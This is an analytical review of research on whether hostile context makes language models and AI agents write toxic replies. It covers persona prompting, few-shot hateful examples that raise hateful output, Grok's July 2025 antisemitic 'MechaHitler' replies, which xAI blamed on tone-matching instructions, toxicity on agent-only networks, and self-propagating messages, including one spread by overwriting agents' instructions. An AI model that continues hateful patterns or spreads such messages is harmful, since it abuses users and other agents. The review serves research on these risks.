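Tsirmpas and colleagues needed heated discussions for a later experiment, so they changed the instructions to tell participants to react to toxic content. Toxicity among the ordinary participants then rose even when there were no trolls. It also rose further with each added troll, which had not happened under the basic instructions. A system prompt that tells an agent to match the tone of a conversation might have the same effects without mentioning toxicity.

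Telling a model to imitate a particular person can have a similar effect. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, started with 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. Six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, with up to 671 billion parameters, wrote replies to tweets that these people had answered. Every prompt included the thread and asked for a reply that fitted the person's profile. In one version, the profile was only a score for the person's political leaning. In the other, it contained the person's usernames, bio and 30 of their tweets as a guide to their tone.

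When the prompt gave only the political leaning, all six models rarely wrote toxic replies (those scoring above 0.6 on Perspective), although the threads were about a bitter election. Toxic replies became more common when the prompt included the tweets, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 exceeded the real people's rate of about 5%. The thread was present both times, so it can't account for the change by itself.

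The researchers also checked whether the models exaggerated a person's toxicity, by ranking each reply against the 30 tweets in the prompt. If a reply were like any other tweet from the same person, it would be the most toxic of the 31 about 3% of the time. For Google's models, the distribution of ranks peaked sharply at the most toxic position. People may well be ruder when answering a political opponent than in their average tweet, which would explain part of this. The 5% figure avoids that problem because it comes from people's own replies to the same tweets, and the two Google models exceeded it too.

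Nudo and colleagues interpret the result as extra context weakening the models' safety training. A simpler reading is that the models followed their instructions, since an accurate imitation of a rude person is rude. The longer prompt also added names and bios, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rude tweets. A test of that effect would replace a person's rude tweets with polite ones and keep everything else the same.

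### Two examples of a hateful reply

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this with an imaginary dialogue in which person A makes a hateful statement about a group and the model writes person B's answer. In a second version, the prompt first shows two other exchanges in which B gives a hateful answer. The experiment used about 2,500 statements in English and somewhat fewer in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged whether each reply was hateful. The table shows the share of replies judged hateful in English and Tamil.

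| Model | English, no examples | English, two examples | Tamil, no examples | Tamil, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v2 | 0.3% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 58.4% |
| SeaLLM v3 7B | 2.9% | 2.3% | 14.6% | 19.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

A hateful statement alone rarely drew a hateful reply in English. Adding two examples of hateful replies to the prompt made such replies more common in some models, and the effect was much larger in Tamil, which probably gets less safety training. SEA-LION went from almost no hateful replies in Tamil to more than half, even though it was built for South-East Asian languages. GPT-4o mini hardly changed in any language. It also judged its own replies, but only very lenient judging could have hidden an effect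 as large as SEA-LION's.

So it matters whether the hostile text is something to respond to or a pattern to continue. A public thread contains both, because when two users trade insults, every insult after the first is also an example of how people in the thread reply. These examples are weaker than the ones Hu and colleagues used, because their prompt showed hateful answers from the character the model was playing.

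The choice of judge can also change the result. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared human labels of online conversations with labels from Anthropic's Claude models, which judged each comment without seeing the one it answered. In Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, replies to toxic comments were about 2.4 times as likely to be toxic as replies to non-toxic ones according to the human labels, but about 1.8 times as likely according to Claude Haiku's. In another collection, where people had tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies, the Claude labels reversed the relationship. A small measured effect could therefore be due to the judge as much as to the conversation.

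### Does longer exposure make it worse?

The results don't support Takács's conclusion that extended exposure wears down a model's safety training. Takács based it on the first toxic reply coming, on average, between rounds 3 and 6. If a toxic reply were equally likely in each of 12 rounds, its average position would be round 6.5, but across the 31 dialogues the first one came at round 4.9 on average. These averages don't suggest that the risk builds up, and it may even have been higher near the start.

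In the group discussions, toxicity clearly grew over time for only one of the six models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and only when trolls were present and participants had instructions to react to them. Because each participant saw just three comments, the hostility must have passed from one comment to the next, as it might among people, rather than come from a long record of abuse.

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) found better evidence of a build-up using transcripts of five real parking disputes that bystanders or participants had filmed. They gave ChatGPT 4.0 one turn at a time, along with everything people had said before it, and asked for the most plausible response by the next speaker. They scored rudeness by adding up insulting phrases, insulting words and uses of "you", then adjusting for length. Calling someone an idiot scores 3 points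 before that adjustment.

ChatGPT's turns were milder than the real ones overall, but they grew ruder as the disputes went on, by about 0.08 points per turn. The interval printed in the paper, 0.1 to 0.14, doesn't contain this estimate, so the lower end is presumably meant to be 0.01. Over 15 turns the increase adds up to 1.2 points, less than half the score for "idiot". Some turns were nastier than the average suggests, including one with a threat to scratch someone's car with a key.

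The model also used sarcasm and other implied rudeness in 27% of its turns, compared with 9% for the people. A classifier that detects insulting words could easily miss this. In one dispute, a woman joined in with "Excuse me" and politely asked the man who was filming to move. ChatGPT's version of her matched the tone of the argument instead, beginning with "Jesus, get a grip".

*ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reported the result as evidence that AI can slip into abusive language when asked to respond in an argument. But the model was writing lines for angry strangers in a car park, and a plausible line for an angry stranger is often rude. The real disputes also tended to become ruder with each turn, so accurate predictions would have become ruder too. Without calm versions of the same disputes, we can't separate the effect of a long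 hostile context from the model's skill at the task. The finding is most relevant to agents told to write as a character or in the style of a community.

### Current models

Few published tests measure whether a current frontier model writes more toxic replies after reading hostile comments. Wang and colleagues (2026) used the right design, a paired comparison, but they mainly studied what happens when agents store and summarise a conversation.

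*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of current models under abuse. It tested eight models in July 2026, each in 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. Each conversation started with an ordinary request, such as help with code or a piece of writing, and over five turns the user went from neutral to frustrated, insulting and finally persistently abusive. Three other language models labelled the replies, and people checked a sample. The table shows the replies to the fifth message.

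| Model | Ended the conversation outright | Stepped back but left a way to continue | Still did some work on the task | Objected to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 17% | 65% |
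| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% | 75% |

None of these labels records whether the reply was insulting or sarcastic, so the study can't rule out contagion in current models. The human check supported the first column better than the second, since people agree more easily on whether a model has ended a conversation than on whether it has stepped back.

The abuse itself, and not only the repetition, seems to have mattered. On the two tasks where Guey and colleagues also tested a user who stayed frustrated but never insulted the model, the model ended the conversation outright in 1 of 64 final replies, compared with 11 of 96 under abuse. The two kinds of conversation also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. The study also doesn't separate the effect of a long hostile history from the effect of a harsher last message, because the messages got worse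 as the conversation got longer.

The user in these tests was also attacking the model, whereas insults in a public thread are often between other people. Evidence from human players of online games suggests that being the target makes a difference. Still, the table shows an influence that toxicity scores miss, because a reply like "I will leave the conversation here" would score close to zero, and so would the help that the model might have given to a politer user.

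## What has happened when AI agents read and post in public?

xAI has said publicly that hateful posts in a thread led Grok to write hateful replies. Its account of what happened in July 2025 is the clearest case from real use, but most of that account rests on the company's word. On social networks where only agents post, hostile replies are more common under hostile posts than under others. Most replies to hostility there are still mild, and none of the studies compared the same thread with and without the hostility.

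### Grok's 16 hours

At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an xAI software update brought back retired instructions on how Grok should interpret posts on X. The next day Grok praised Hitler, wrote antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem that morning and disabled Grok's replies later that day, after the old instructions had been live for 16 hours. On July 9 xAI's founder, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI published a fuller explanation late on July 11, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it.

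To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging.

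According to xAI, the line about tone and context made Grok prioritize following earlier posts in the thread, even hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. xAI also said, in a passage Willison reproduced, that the instructions reinforced any leanings users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

If that is right, neither the thread nor the instructions would have been enough alone. Tsirmpas and colleagues saw the same combination in simulated discussions, where trolls made other participants more toxic only after the researchers told those participants to react to toxic content. This result makes xAI's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

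xAI's tests, as it describes them, also leave a gap. If hateful replies stop when a line is removed, the line mattered. To show that the thread mattered too, xAI would have needed a paired comparison. Its statement mentions none and gives no figures for how many replies it tested or how many were hateful. Engadget reports that some of Grok's Nazi references came without anyone asking for them. The threads around those replies may still have been hateful, but the line about not fearing to offend people could also have produced them in a civil thread.

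Outsiders could see Grok's replies and when they stopped. They have only xAI's word for when the update happened, that the old instructions returned by accident, what the tests showed, and that the fault lay in the instructions and not in the underlying model. The last claim is convenient for the company, since a line of text is much easier to fix than a badly trained model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* gives another reason for scepticism. Musk had promoted Grok as a political counterweight to models like ChatGPT and had talked of training it on "politically incorrect facts", so the offensive line was close to the product's stated purpose.

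xAI then published Grok's new system prompt. It still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, but it told Grok to assume that views taken from X users were biased, which is nearly the opposite of reflecting their tone. Publication lets outsiders read the instructions. As The Decoder points out, they still know little about how xAI trained the model, so they can't check how much of the behaviour came from there.

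*Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 requests to Grok and its answers, found that 79.8% of the requests were replies in existing threads. The typical answer reached few people, with a median of 44 views and no likes.

It is harder to establish how often Grok is hostile on an ordinary day. *@GrokSet* (2026), another collection of Grok's conversations, treats its toxicity rate as a lower bound because moderators may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers could collect them. But the researchers also warn that their sampling may favour busy or controversial topics, which would raise the measured rate. The true rate across all of Grok's replies could therefore be higher or lower than the one they report.

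### Counting exposure on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, launched in 2023, is a social network where a language model runs every account. A person describes an agent's personality and interests, and the agent posts, comments, likes and follows by itself. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) studied about 75,000 of these agents and about 8 million of their English posts and comments. They couldn't see which posts an agent had read, so they counted it as exposed only to those it had commented on. They classed a text as toxic if its Detoxify score was in the top tenth, and report that a fixed threshold of 0.5 led to the same findings. They conclude that exposure to toxic posts plays a central part in making agents toxic.

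Much of the study's evidence could appear even on a site where posts had no influence on replies, because an agent that comments a lot will have higher counts of every kind of comment. The number of toxic replies an agent wrote had a correlation of 0.749 with the number of toxic posts it had answered, and 0.745 with the number of non-toxic posts it had answered.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that agents on a site write an average of 100 comments each, with a standard deviation of 100. One in ten of the posts they answer is toxic, and one in ten of their comments is toxic, regardless of the post. Across agents, the number of toxic comments written would then have a correlation of about 0.92 with the number of toxic posts answered and about 0.96 with the number of non-toxic posts answered.

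Coppolillo and colleagues also found that an agent's chance of having written at least one toxic reply rose steadily with the number of posts it had answered, and was close to certainty by 150. They interpret this as an effect of repeated exposure, but the chance would rise as replies accumulate even if the agent didn't change, just as it did with 25 tries per prompt in *RealToxicityPrompts*. If every reply has a constant 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply is 18% after 10 replies, 64% after 50 and 95% after 150.

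A comparison between toxic and non-toxic posts looks more convincing. Agents were more likely to write a toxic reply after a given number of toxic posts than after the same number of non-toxic ones. But it isn't clear whether the researchers counted only the replies to those posts. If they counted every reply, the comparison is unfair. On a site where one post in ten is toxic, an agent that has answered 10 toxic posts has probably answered about 90 others, while an agent that has answered 10 non-toxic posts has probably answered only about one toxic post. The degree of toxicity also made no clear difference, since posts in the top 5% of toxicity scores had no significantly greater effect than posts in the next 5%.

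### Influenced and spontaneous toxicity

To separate agents that react to hostility from agents that start it, Coppolillo and colleagues gave each agent two rates. Let $A$ be the number of toxic posts an agent answered, $a$ the number of its toxic replies to those posts, and $b$ the number of its toxic replies to non-toxic posts. Then

$$\text{influence-driven rate} = \frac{a}{A} \qquad\qquad \text{spontaneous rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

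The influence-driven rate is the share of toxic posts that drew a toxic reply from the agent. The spontaneous rate is the share of the agent's toxic replies that were under non-toxic posts. The two rates had a correlation of −0.814 across agents. The researchers conclude that some agents mainly react to toxicity while others produce it unprovoked, and that the two groups need different safeguards.

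The formulas produce a negative correlation without any such groups. The count $a$ is on the top of the first fraction and on the bottom of the second, so one more toxic reply to a toxic post raises the first rate and lowers the second (unless $b$ is zero). Imagine agents that each answer one toxic and one non-toxic post, and whose replies are toxic half the time regardless of the post. A quarter of them write no toxic replies and have no spontaneous rate, because it would mean dividing by zero. The others fall into three equally common groups:

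| Toxic replies (invented agents) | Influence-driven rate | Spontaneous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under the toxic post only | 1 | 0 |
| Under the non-toxic post only | 0 | 1 |
| Under both | 1 | 0.5 |

The correlation is −0.87 even though these agents are identical and their results differ only by chance. Real agents differ in how toxic they are overall, which should weaken the built-in correlation. Some of the −0.814 may therefore reflect real differences between agents, but that figure can't show how much.

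The spontaneous rate also depends on which posts an agent answers. An agent that comments only on polite posts and writes one toxic reply in a thousand has a spontaneous rate of 100%. A better measure of influence would compare how often the same agent is toxic under toxic and non-toxic posts. This would hold the agent's description, model and level of activity constant.

In the audit's last main result, standard classifiers predicted with 87% accuracy whether an agent had ever written a toxic reply, using only the number of toxic posts it had answered. Always guessing "yes" would be right 61% of the time, because 61% of the agents had written one. The 26-point gain is large, but the number of toxic posts answered again partly reflects how much an agent comments, and an agent with hundreds of comments has probably written at least one toxic one. Repeating the prediction with the total number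 of comments would test whether comment volume explains the result. Until someone does that, the 87% is weak support for the researchers' suggestion that operators could use exposure as an early warning.

Better evidence of a link is that more than half of the toxic replies in the audit came under toxic posts, a result the researchers mention only in passing. The audit's definition of toxic covered about a tenth of all the text. If about a tenth of the posts that agents answered were also toxic, chance would put only about a tenth of the toxic replies under them, and a toxic reply would be at least nine times as likely under a toxic post as under any other. The researchers don't report what share of the answered posts was toxic, so the true ratio could be much lower, and some of it would come from replies that quote the post or share its subject.

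Some agents were also built to be toxic. Coppolillo and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the descriptions of agents that had written toxic replies, and it classified about 32% of them as set up for toxic content. The definition was broad and included conspiracy theories and sexual content, which was the largest category. An agent described as a crude flirt may both seek out crude posts and answer them crudely. The rest had no such explicit instruction, though a description can encourage rudeness without asking for it.

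The models on Chirper.ai are also old. Nous-Capybara, an open model with 34 billion parameters, wrote 48% of the content, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote another 35%. Most of the rest came from open models that hobbyists had adapted, some of which, such as Dolphin and Spicyboros, were meant to refuse less. GPT-4 wrote 0.3%. Even a clean measurement of contagion on the platform would therefore be weak evidence about the assistants that companies put into public threads now.

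### Who follows whom

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined 32,000 Chirper.ai agents and 7 million posts from April 2023 to May 2024. It found that 31% of agents had written at least one post that scored above 0.5 on Perspective. That is about half the 61% in the other study, which used a different classifier and threshold and looked only at comments. The toxic posts came from many moderately toxic agents rather than a few extreme ones.

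Hashemi and Macy then asked whether toxic agents follow each other. They used an assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if agents follow toxic and non-toxic accounts at random and 1 if the two groups are completely separate. The coefficient was 0.064 on Chirper.ai, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When they counted only agents with at least four toxic posts as toxic, it rose to 0.100, which is still below both human figures.

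This looks like weak evidence that hostility spreads less easily between agents than between people. A network can cluster without contagion if similar accounts choose to follow each other, and Hashemi and Macy found that agents did prefer similar accounts from the start. The follow network also may not show what agents read. Coppolillo and colleagues tried to use it that way but gave up because whom an agent followed had no meaningful relation to the posts it liked or commented on. Hashemi and Macy describe their own work as descriptive, not causal.

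### Replies on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is a more recent test. Two studies compared what follows hostile or negative text there with what follows other text. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered the site's first month and used a small OpenAI model to label comments as hostile if they openly attacked another agent. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) covered January 27 to May 6 and used a classifier to label text as negative, neutral or positive. Negative text needn't be toxic, since a polite complaint about a crashed server would count as negative.

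| What the researchers counted on Moltbook | After hostile or negative text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments under a post | 13.7% (hostile post) | 3.6% (other posts) |
| Hostile comments after an early comment | 25.9% (hostile comment) | 11.1% (other comments) |
| Negative replies | 29.7% (negative text) | 17.4% (neutral text) |

The two groups describe similar patterns very differently. Feng and colleagues call hostility contagious, while Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents neutralise negativity, because 53% of replies to negative text were neutral. Both descriptions fit the data, because most replies to hostile or negative text are mild, but hostile or negative replies are still more common there than in replies to other text.

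Evidence of contagion depends on the comparison with other threads. Ben chaabane and colleagues created a useful baseline by shuffling the replies at random, which reduced the share of negative replies to negative text from 29.7% to 19.6%. The 10-point difference shows that replies are related to the text they answer, but the reason could be the subject rather than the tone, as with the comments on CNN.com. Feng and colleagues' figures have the same weakness.

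Very active accounts also explain some of the pattern. When Ben chaabane and colleagues left out the most active tenth of agents, the rate of negative replies to negative text fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. They don't give the matching figure for replies to neutral text, so we can't tell how much of the gap remained.

They also looked for slower contagion, in which negative posts one day lead to negative comments the next. The correlation between the mood of posts and comments was 0.55 on the same day and 0.54 a day later. They take the lack of a stronger next-day link as a sign that negativity doesn't spread over time. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median time to a post's first comment on Moltbook is 55 seconds. Contagion at that speed would show up within the day, so a next-day comparison would miss it.

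Hostility also has little chance to escalate on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. An insulted agent usually doesn't answer because it never sees the insult. Feng and colleagues found that most hostile comments got no reply at all, which they describe as agents choosing to disengage. Since almost nothing on the site gets a reply, the lack of replies probably has more to do with how the agents' software schedules their visits than with how they respond to abuse.

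### Is 29.8% a low number?

Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 2.5 million Moltbook posts and comments by type of harm. Only 29.8% of the comments they labelled toxic were under posts with the same label, compared with 61.0% of safe comments under safe posts. They see this as evidence that toxicity comes mostly from the commenters rather than the posts.

The comparison is misleading because safe text is far more common than toxic text. About 39% of all items were safe, so a safe comment would often appear under a safe post by chance. Only 3.1% of items were toxic, so if toxic comments were scattered at random, roughly 3% of them would be under toxic posts. The actual figure is nearly ten times that. For safe comments, the actual figure is only about 1.6 times what chance would produce. Relative to chance, the link between comments and posts is strongest for toxicity.

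The tenfold figure is approximate, because the 3.1% covers both posts and comments and because toxic posts may attract more comments than others. Part of the link must also come from the subject. In political discussions, 35.6% of items were toxic, so a toxic post and a toxic comment may have only politics in common. The labelling method could also add to the link. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then gave it the label of the most similar human-labelled examples. A comment may therefore be labelled toxic partly because it discusses the same thing as a toxic post.

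Still, 70% of toxic comments were under posts that weren't labelled toxic, so a hostile opening post can't explain them. Earlier hostile comments might explain some, but this comparison covers only the opening post.

On Moltbook, ten of the 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of everything labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. This combined category is much broader than toxicity and makes up 27.6% of all items, mostly manipulative rhetoric, scams and the like. Several of the ten accounts behaved more like spammers than participants in a discussion. The most prolific posted near-copies of the same text, two wrote almost nothing except harmful content, and all ten stayed on the subject of the post less often than the average author. Such accounts would probably post the same things under any thread, so cleaning up what they read would do little to stop them.

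On Chirper.ai, by contrast, Hashemi and Macy found toxicity spread across many agents. The two studies measured different things, and the sites differ in their models and in how people set up the agents, so there's no reason to expect one pattern everywhere.

### A search for ideas that spread themselves

If hostility can pass from one agent to another, the worst case is a message that every agent passes on after reading it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) searched Moltbook for such messages. They began with 1.4 million posts up to March 18, 2026, and removed half as spam about a single crypto token. They then used keywords such as "repost this" to narrow the rest to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that about 2,000 of those, by some 400 authors, were attempts to spread an idea from agent to agent. Finally, the researchers looked for later posts that shared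 links, unusual names or runs of ten words with these attempts, or that resembled them in meaning.

One account or a handful had written most of the posts in nearly all the clusters that at first looked like successful spread. The largest cluster was a message asking agents to post in a particular community, append the same invitation to all their future posts and save the rule in memory. Seven accounts, probably controlled by one person, posted it on a synchronised schedule. A few other agents did as it asked, but nobody seems to have picked it up from them, and they stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

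The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, a mock religion for agents. Posts about it continued for a while after its main promoter started posting less. It had also become popular among people, so some agents may have joined because their owners told them to.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local copy of Moltbook and tried to design messages that would spread on it. Their usual method failed there, although it had worked when agents messaged each other directly. Agents trusted posts on a social network less than direct messages, and the other posts in the feed diluted the message. When an agent passed the message on, that agent's version was too weak to convince the next agent. They got moderate spread on one model, but only by adding a script that overwrote the agent's instructions, which is closer to a conventional computer virus than to persuasion.

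These results are evidence against runaway spread on Moltbook, but they cover only explicit requests to pass something on. An agent can pick up a sneering tone from a thread without being asked to, and a search for phrases like "repost this" wouldn't detect that.

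## Do people and models pick up hostility for the same reasons?

People and language models pick up hostility for only partly the same reasons. People seem to treat others' hostile comments as a sign of what is acceptable, and being insulted can also make them angry. A language model learns from human writing which comments tend to follow which, so it can continue a hostile pattern without anger or any concern for what the group thinks. Further training makes an assistant very unlikely to reply with hostility, but that protection weakens when the instructions ask for imitation.

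### Bad moods

If hostility spreads by putting people in a bad mood, it should follow them into other threads. Cheng and colleagues looked for this on CNN.com by comparing pairs of people whose posts readers had never flagged before. Both people in a pair posted in the same discussion, but only one wrote a post that readers flagged. When these people next posted in a different discussion, readers flagged 4.6% of the posts by those who had just been flagged and 2.1% of the posts by the others. In a second comparison, neither person had written a flagged post, but one had taken part in a branch where someone else had. Readers flagged 2.2% of the next posts by people who had been in those branches and 1.7% of the next posts by the others.

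The first gap is weak evidence of contagion, because someone who has just written one flagged post is probably more likely than average to write another, whatever their mood. The second gap is better evidence, but it is only half a percentage point, and people who join heated branches may differ from people who avoid them. The timing fits the mood explanation better. A person's next post after a flagged one was most likely to be flagged if it came within five minutes, and the risk fell gradually after that. But Cheng and colleagues note that people with more self-control may also wait longer before posting.

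Their quiz experiment shows more firmly that mood matters, since people who had just failed a hard quiz trolled more even under ordinary comments. It doesn't show that hostile comments make people hostile by worsening their mood, because people filled in the mood questionnaire before they saw any comments. The browser-extension experiments by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give some reason to doubt that explanation, because hiding toxic posts made people's own posts less toxic but, in the later experiment, left their mental health slightly worse.

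### What other people get away with

Readers can also infer a forum's norms from its comments. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some people in the quiz experiment disliked the article from the start, and that the troll comments made it seem more acceptable to say so. If so, the same person should behave differently in forums with different norms.

In *From Toxicity to Conformity*, Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 500 million messages from Telegram, a messaging app with large group chats. They studied people who had written at least 100 messages in each of two or more chats. On average, the more two chats differed in toxicity, the more the same person's rate of toxic messages differed between them. This compares each person's messages with their own in another chat, so rude people choosing rude chats can't easily explain the result. Differences in subject could explain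 some of it, since someone may write differently about a war than about recipes without being influenced by anyone else in the chat.

The correlations for this comparison, 0.82 to 0.99 across six datasets, make the pattern look tighter than it is because Alvisi and colleagues first averaged people into groups, which removes most of the variation between individuals. They also found more "conformists" among people who wrote more messages, and linked this to greater exposure to a chat's norms. But short records also make more people look unaffected by their surroundings, because an occasional habit is harder to detect in fewer messages. A person whose messages are toxic 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of writing no toxic messages in 50, and a 13% chance of writing none in 200.

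Alvisi and colleagues cite earlier Reddit research that provides evidence against a lasting mood as the explanation. Rajadesingan and colleagues (2020) found that people on political forums quickly adapted to each forum's level of toxicity and didn't carry it to other forums. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that after Reddit banned several hate forums, their members didn't continue the same kind of hate speech in the forums they joined next. A mood that fades within an hour could still contribute, but it wouldn't explain months-long differences between communities.

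Another common explanation for rudeness online is weaker inhibition, which people often blame on anonymity. *Resolving the Ethical Tension* (Yadin, Yahav and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites an experiment by Zimmerman and Ybarra in which identifiable people were more civil, but also work by Rösner and Krämer in which other people's behaviour mattered more than anonymity. Weak inhibition can explain why people are ruder online than in person, but it applies to civil and hostile threads alike. It can explain contagion only if something in the thread weakens inhibition further, and the obvious candidate is seeing what others get away with.

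Yadin and colleagues also ran experiments with Facebook-style articles and comments. Uncivil comments at the top or bottom of the list, especially the bottom, made people more likely to write uncivil comments themselves, but those in the middle had no significant effect. If people do infer what is acceptable from other comments, they seem to rely on the few they notice rather than the whole thread.

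### Retaliation and taking sides

An insult can provoke its target to insult back. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (Aleksandric, Pankaj and colleagues, 2023) counted emotional words in the Twitter conversations from the earlier study of toxic replies. People whose tweets drew toxic replies expressed more anger, sadness and anxiety than people with similar accounts whose tweets didn't. Among people who received at least one toxic reply, those who received more toxicity expressed more sadness but not more anger, so one insult may provoke about as much anger as several. The analysis also adjusted for emotional words in the opening tweet, but a tweet can be provocative without containing any.

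Retaliation can't fully explain why people pick up hostility, because a flagged opening post on CNN.com was associated with more flags even after Cheng and colleagues excluded everyone who had replied to it. In *How social media users adopt the toxic behaviors*, Zoizner and Levy (2025) compared about a million tweets by 12,481 Twitter users in Israel with about six million from the accounts they followed, during 2023, a year of intense political conflict. Toxicity from members of a user's own group was the main predictor of the user's own toxicity, whereas retaliation would predict that toxicity from opponents matters most. Toxicity from the other side had a smaller and less consistent link. Impoliteness from a user's own side was also associated with more intolerance toward political groups, which suggests that people picked up more than a tone.

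This is compatible with the Call of Duty results, where toxic speech from opponents had a larger effect than toxic speech from teammates outside the player's group, because reading an opponent's rude tweet differs from hearing an insult from someone who has just beaten you. Zoizner and Levy's data are also observational, so people on the same side may have reacted to the same news rather than to each other.

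*The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions* avoids that problem with an experiment. People used an app in which GPT-4 played the other users, and the researchers varied how uncivil the political discussions were. People with the uncivil feed commented less on political posts but wrote more posts of their own, and what they wrote contained more profanity and insults. They also thought worse of the other party's voters, but their opinion of their own party's voters didn't change. The best-supported explanation for how people pick up hostility aimed at others is that they infer from it what is acceptable, especially when it comes from their own side. Retaliation probably adds to the effect when they are the target.

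### How a hostile thread leads a model to a hostile reply

A raw model, meaning one trained only to predict text, writes hostile replies in hostile threads because it read many threads in training where toxic comments followed toxic comments. For prediction, it makes no difference why those comments clustered. A model trained on the invented site described earlier, where comments had no effect on each other, would still learn to write toxic comments after toxic ones. A paired comparison would then show contagion in the model but not in the people it learned from.

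A model can also learn a pattern from the context. If a prompt shows several questions answered in rhyme, the model will probably answer the next one in rhyme, although its parameters haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It would explain why two examples of hateful replies had such a large effect on some models in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

The context also contains clues about who is writing. A raw model has to continue text by doctors, children and trolls, and it predicts better if it infers which of them is writing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes research along these lines. Shanahan and colleagues treat a chatbot as a simulator that maintains a range of possible characters. Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant is a blend of character types learned from human text,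 which suggests that later training selects a character more than it builds one from nothing.

Finally, the model's operator may have instructed it to match the thread's tone, as happened with Grok in July 2025. The model can then write a hostile reply because it is following instructions, without confusing who is speaking.

### A toy calculation

An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose each hostile comment triples the odds that the next speaker is hostile. After $n$ hostile comments,

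$$\text{odds} = \text{starting odds} \times 3^n$$

If a raw model continuing an ordinary thread starts with 1 to 99 odds of hostility, three hostile comments raise the odds to 27 to 99, a 21% chance. In this example, a trained assistant starts with a one in a million chance.

| Hostile comments | Raw model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 71% | 0.02% |
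| 10 | 99.8% | 5.6% |

Both columns use the same rule and the same thread. The raw model becomes hostile within a few comments, while the assistant stays polite because its training has made a hostile assistant very improbable. Telling the assistant to imitate a commenter removes that protection, even with no additional hostile comments in the thread, because the model is now writing as a commenter, whose starting odds may be 1 to 99 again. This fits the results of Nudo and colleagues, whose models rarely wrote toxic replies until the prompt gave them a particular person's tweets to imitate.

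The factor of three is invented, but the CNN.com figures are in the same range. A rise from 2% to 49% over four flagged posts means the odds grew by a factor of about 2.6 per post. In the quiz experiment, three troll comments raised the odds by a factor of 1.7, or only about 1.2 per comment. Much of the difference probably comes from CNN.com threads that were heated for other reasons. A person is affected only by the comments themselves, whereas a raw model trained on such threads would learn the whole pattern, including the hostility that had other causes.

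The calculation also overestimates how hostile the assistant becomes in long threads. It gives the assistant a 35% chance of hostility after 12 hostile comments, but the assistants that Takács tested with up to 12 abusive messages rarely wrote insults. Hostile comments in one thread overlap as evidence, so once three have shown that the thread is hostile, a fourth adds little. A comment by another named user is also stronger evidence about that user than about the assistant.

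### Inside the model before it replies

As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotions. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, and they can measure how strongly the model's activations follow that direction at any point in another text.

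The most useful place to measure the emotion directions is the colon after the word "Assistant", which the conversation format puts between the user's message and the reply. On eight test prompts, the directions' strength at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with their strength during the reply, compared with 0.59 for their strength at the end of the user's message. The correlation between the end of the user's message and the colon was only 0.11, so the model wasn't simply carrying over the user's mood. For example, the "loving" direction became stronger at the colon for all eight prompts, including one from a user who said that AI made them nervous.

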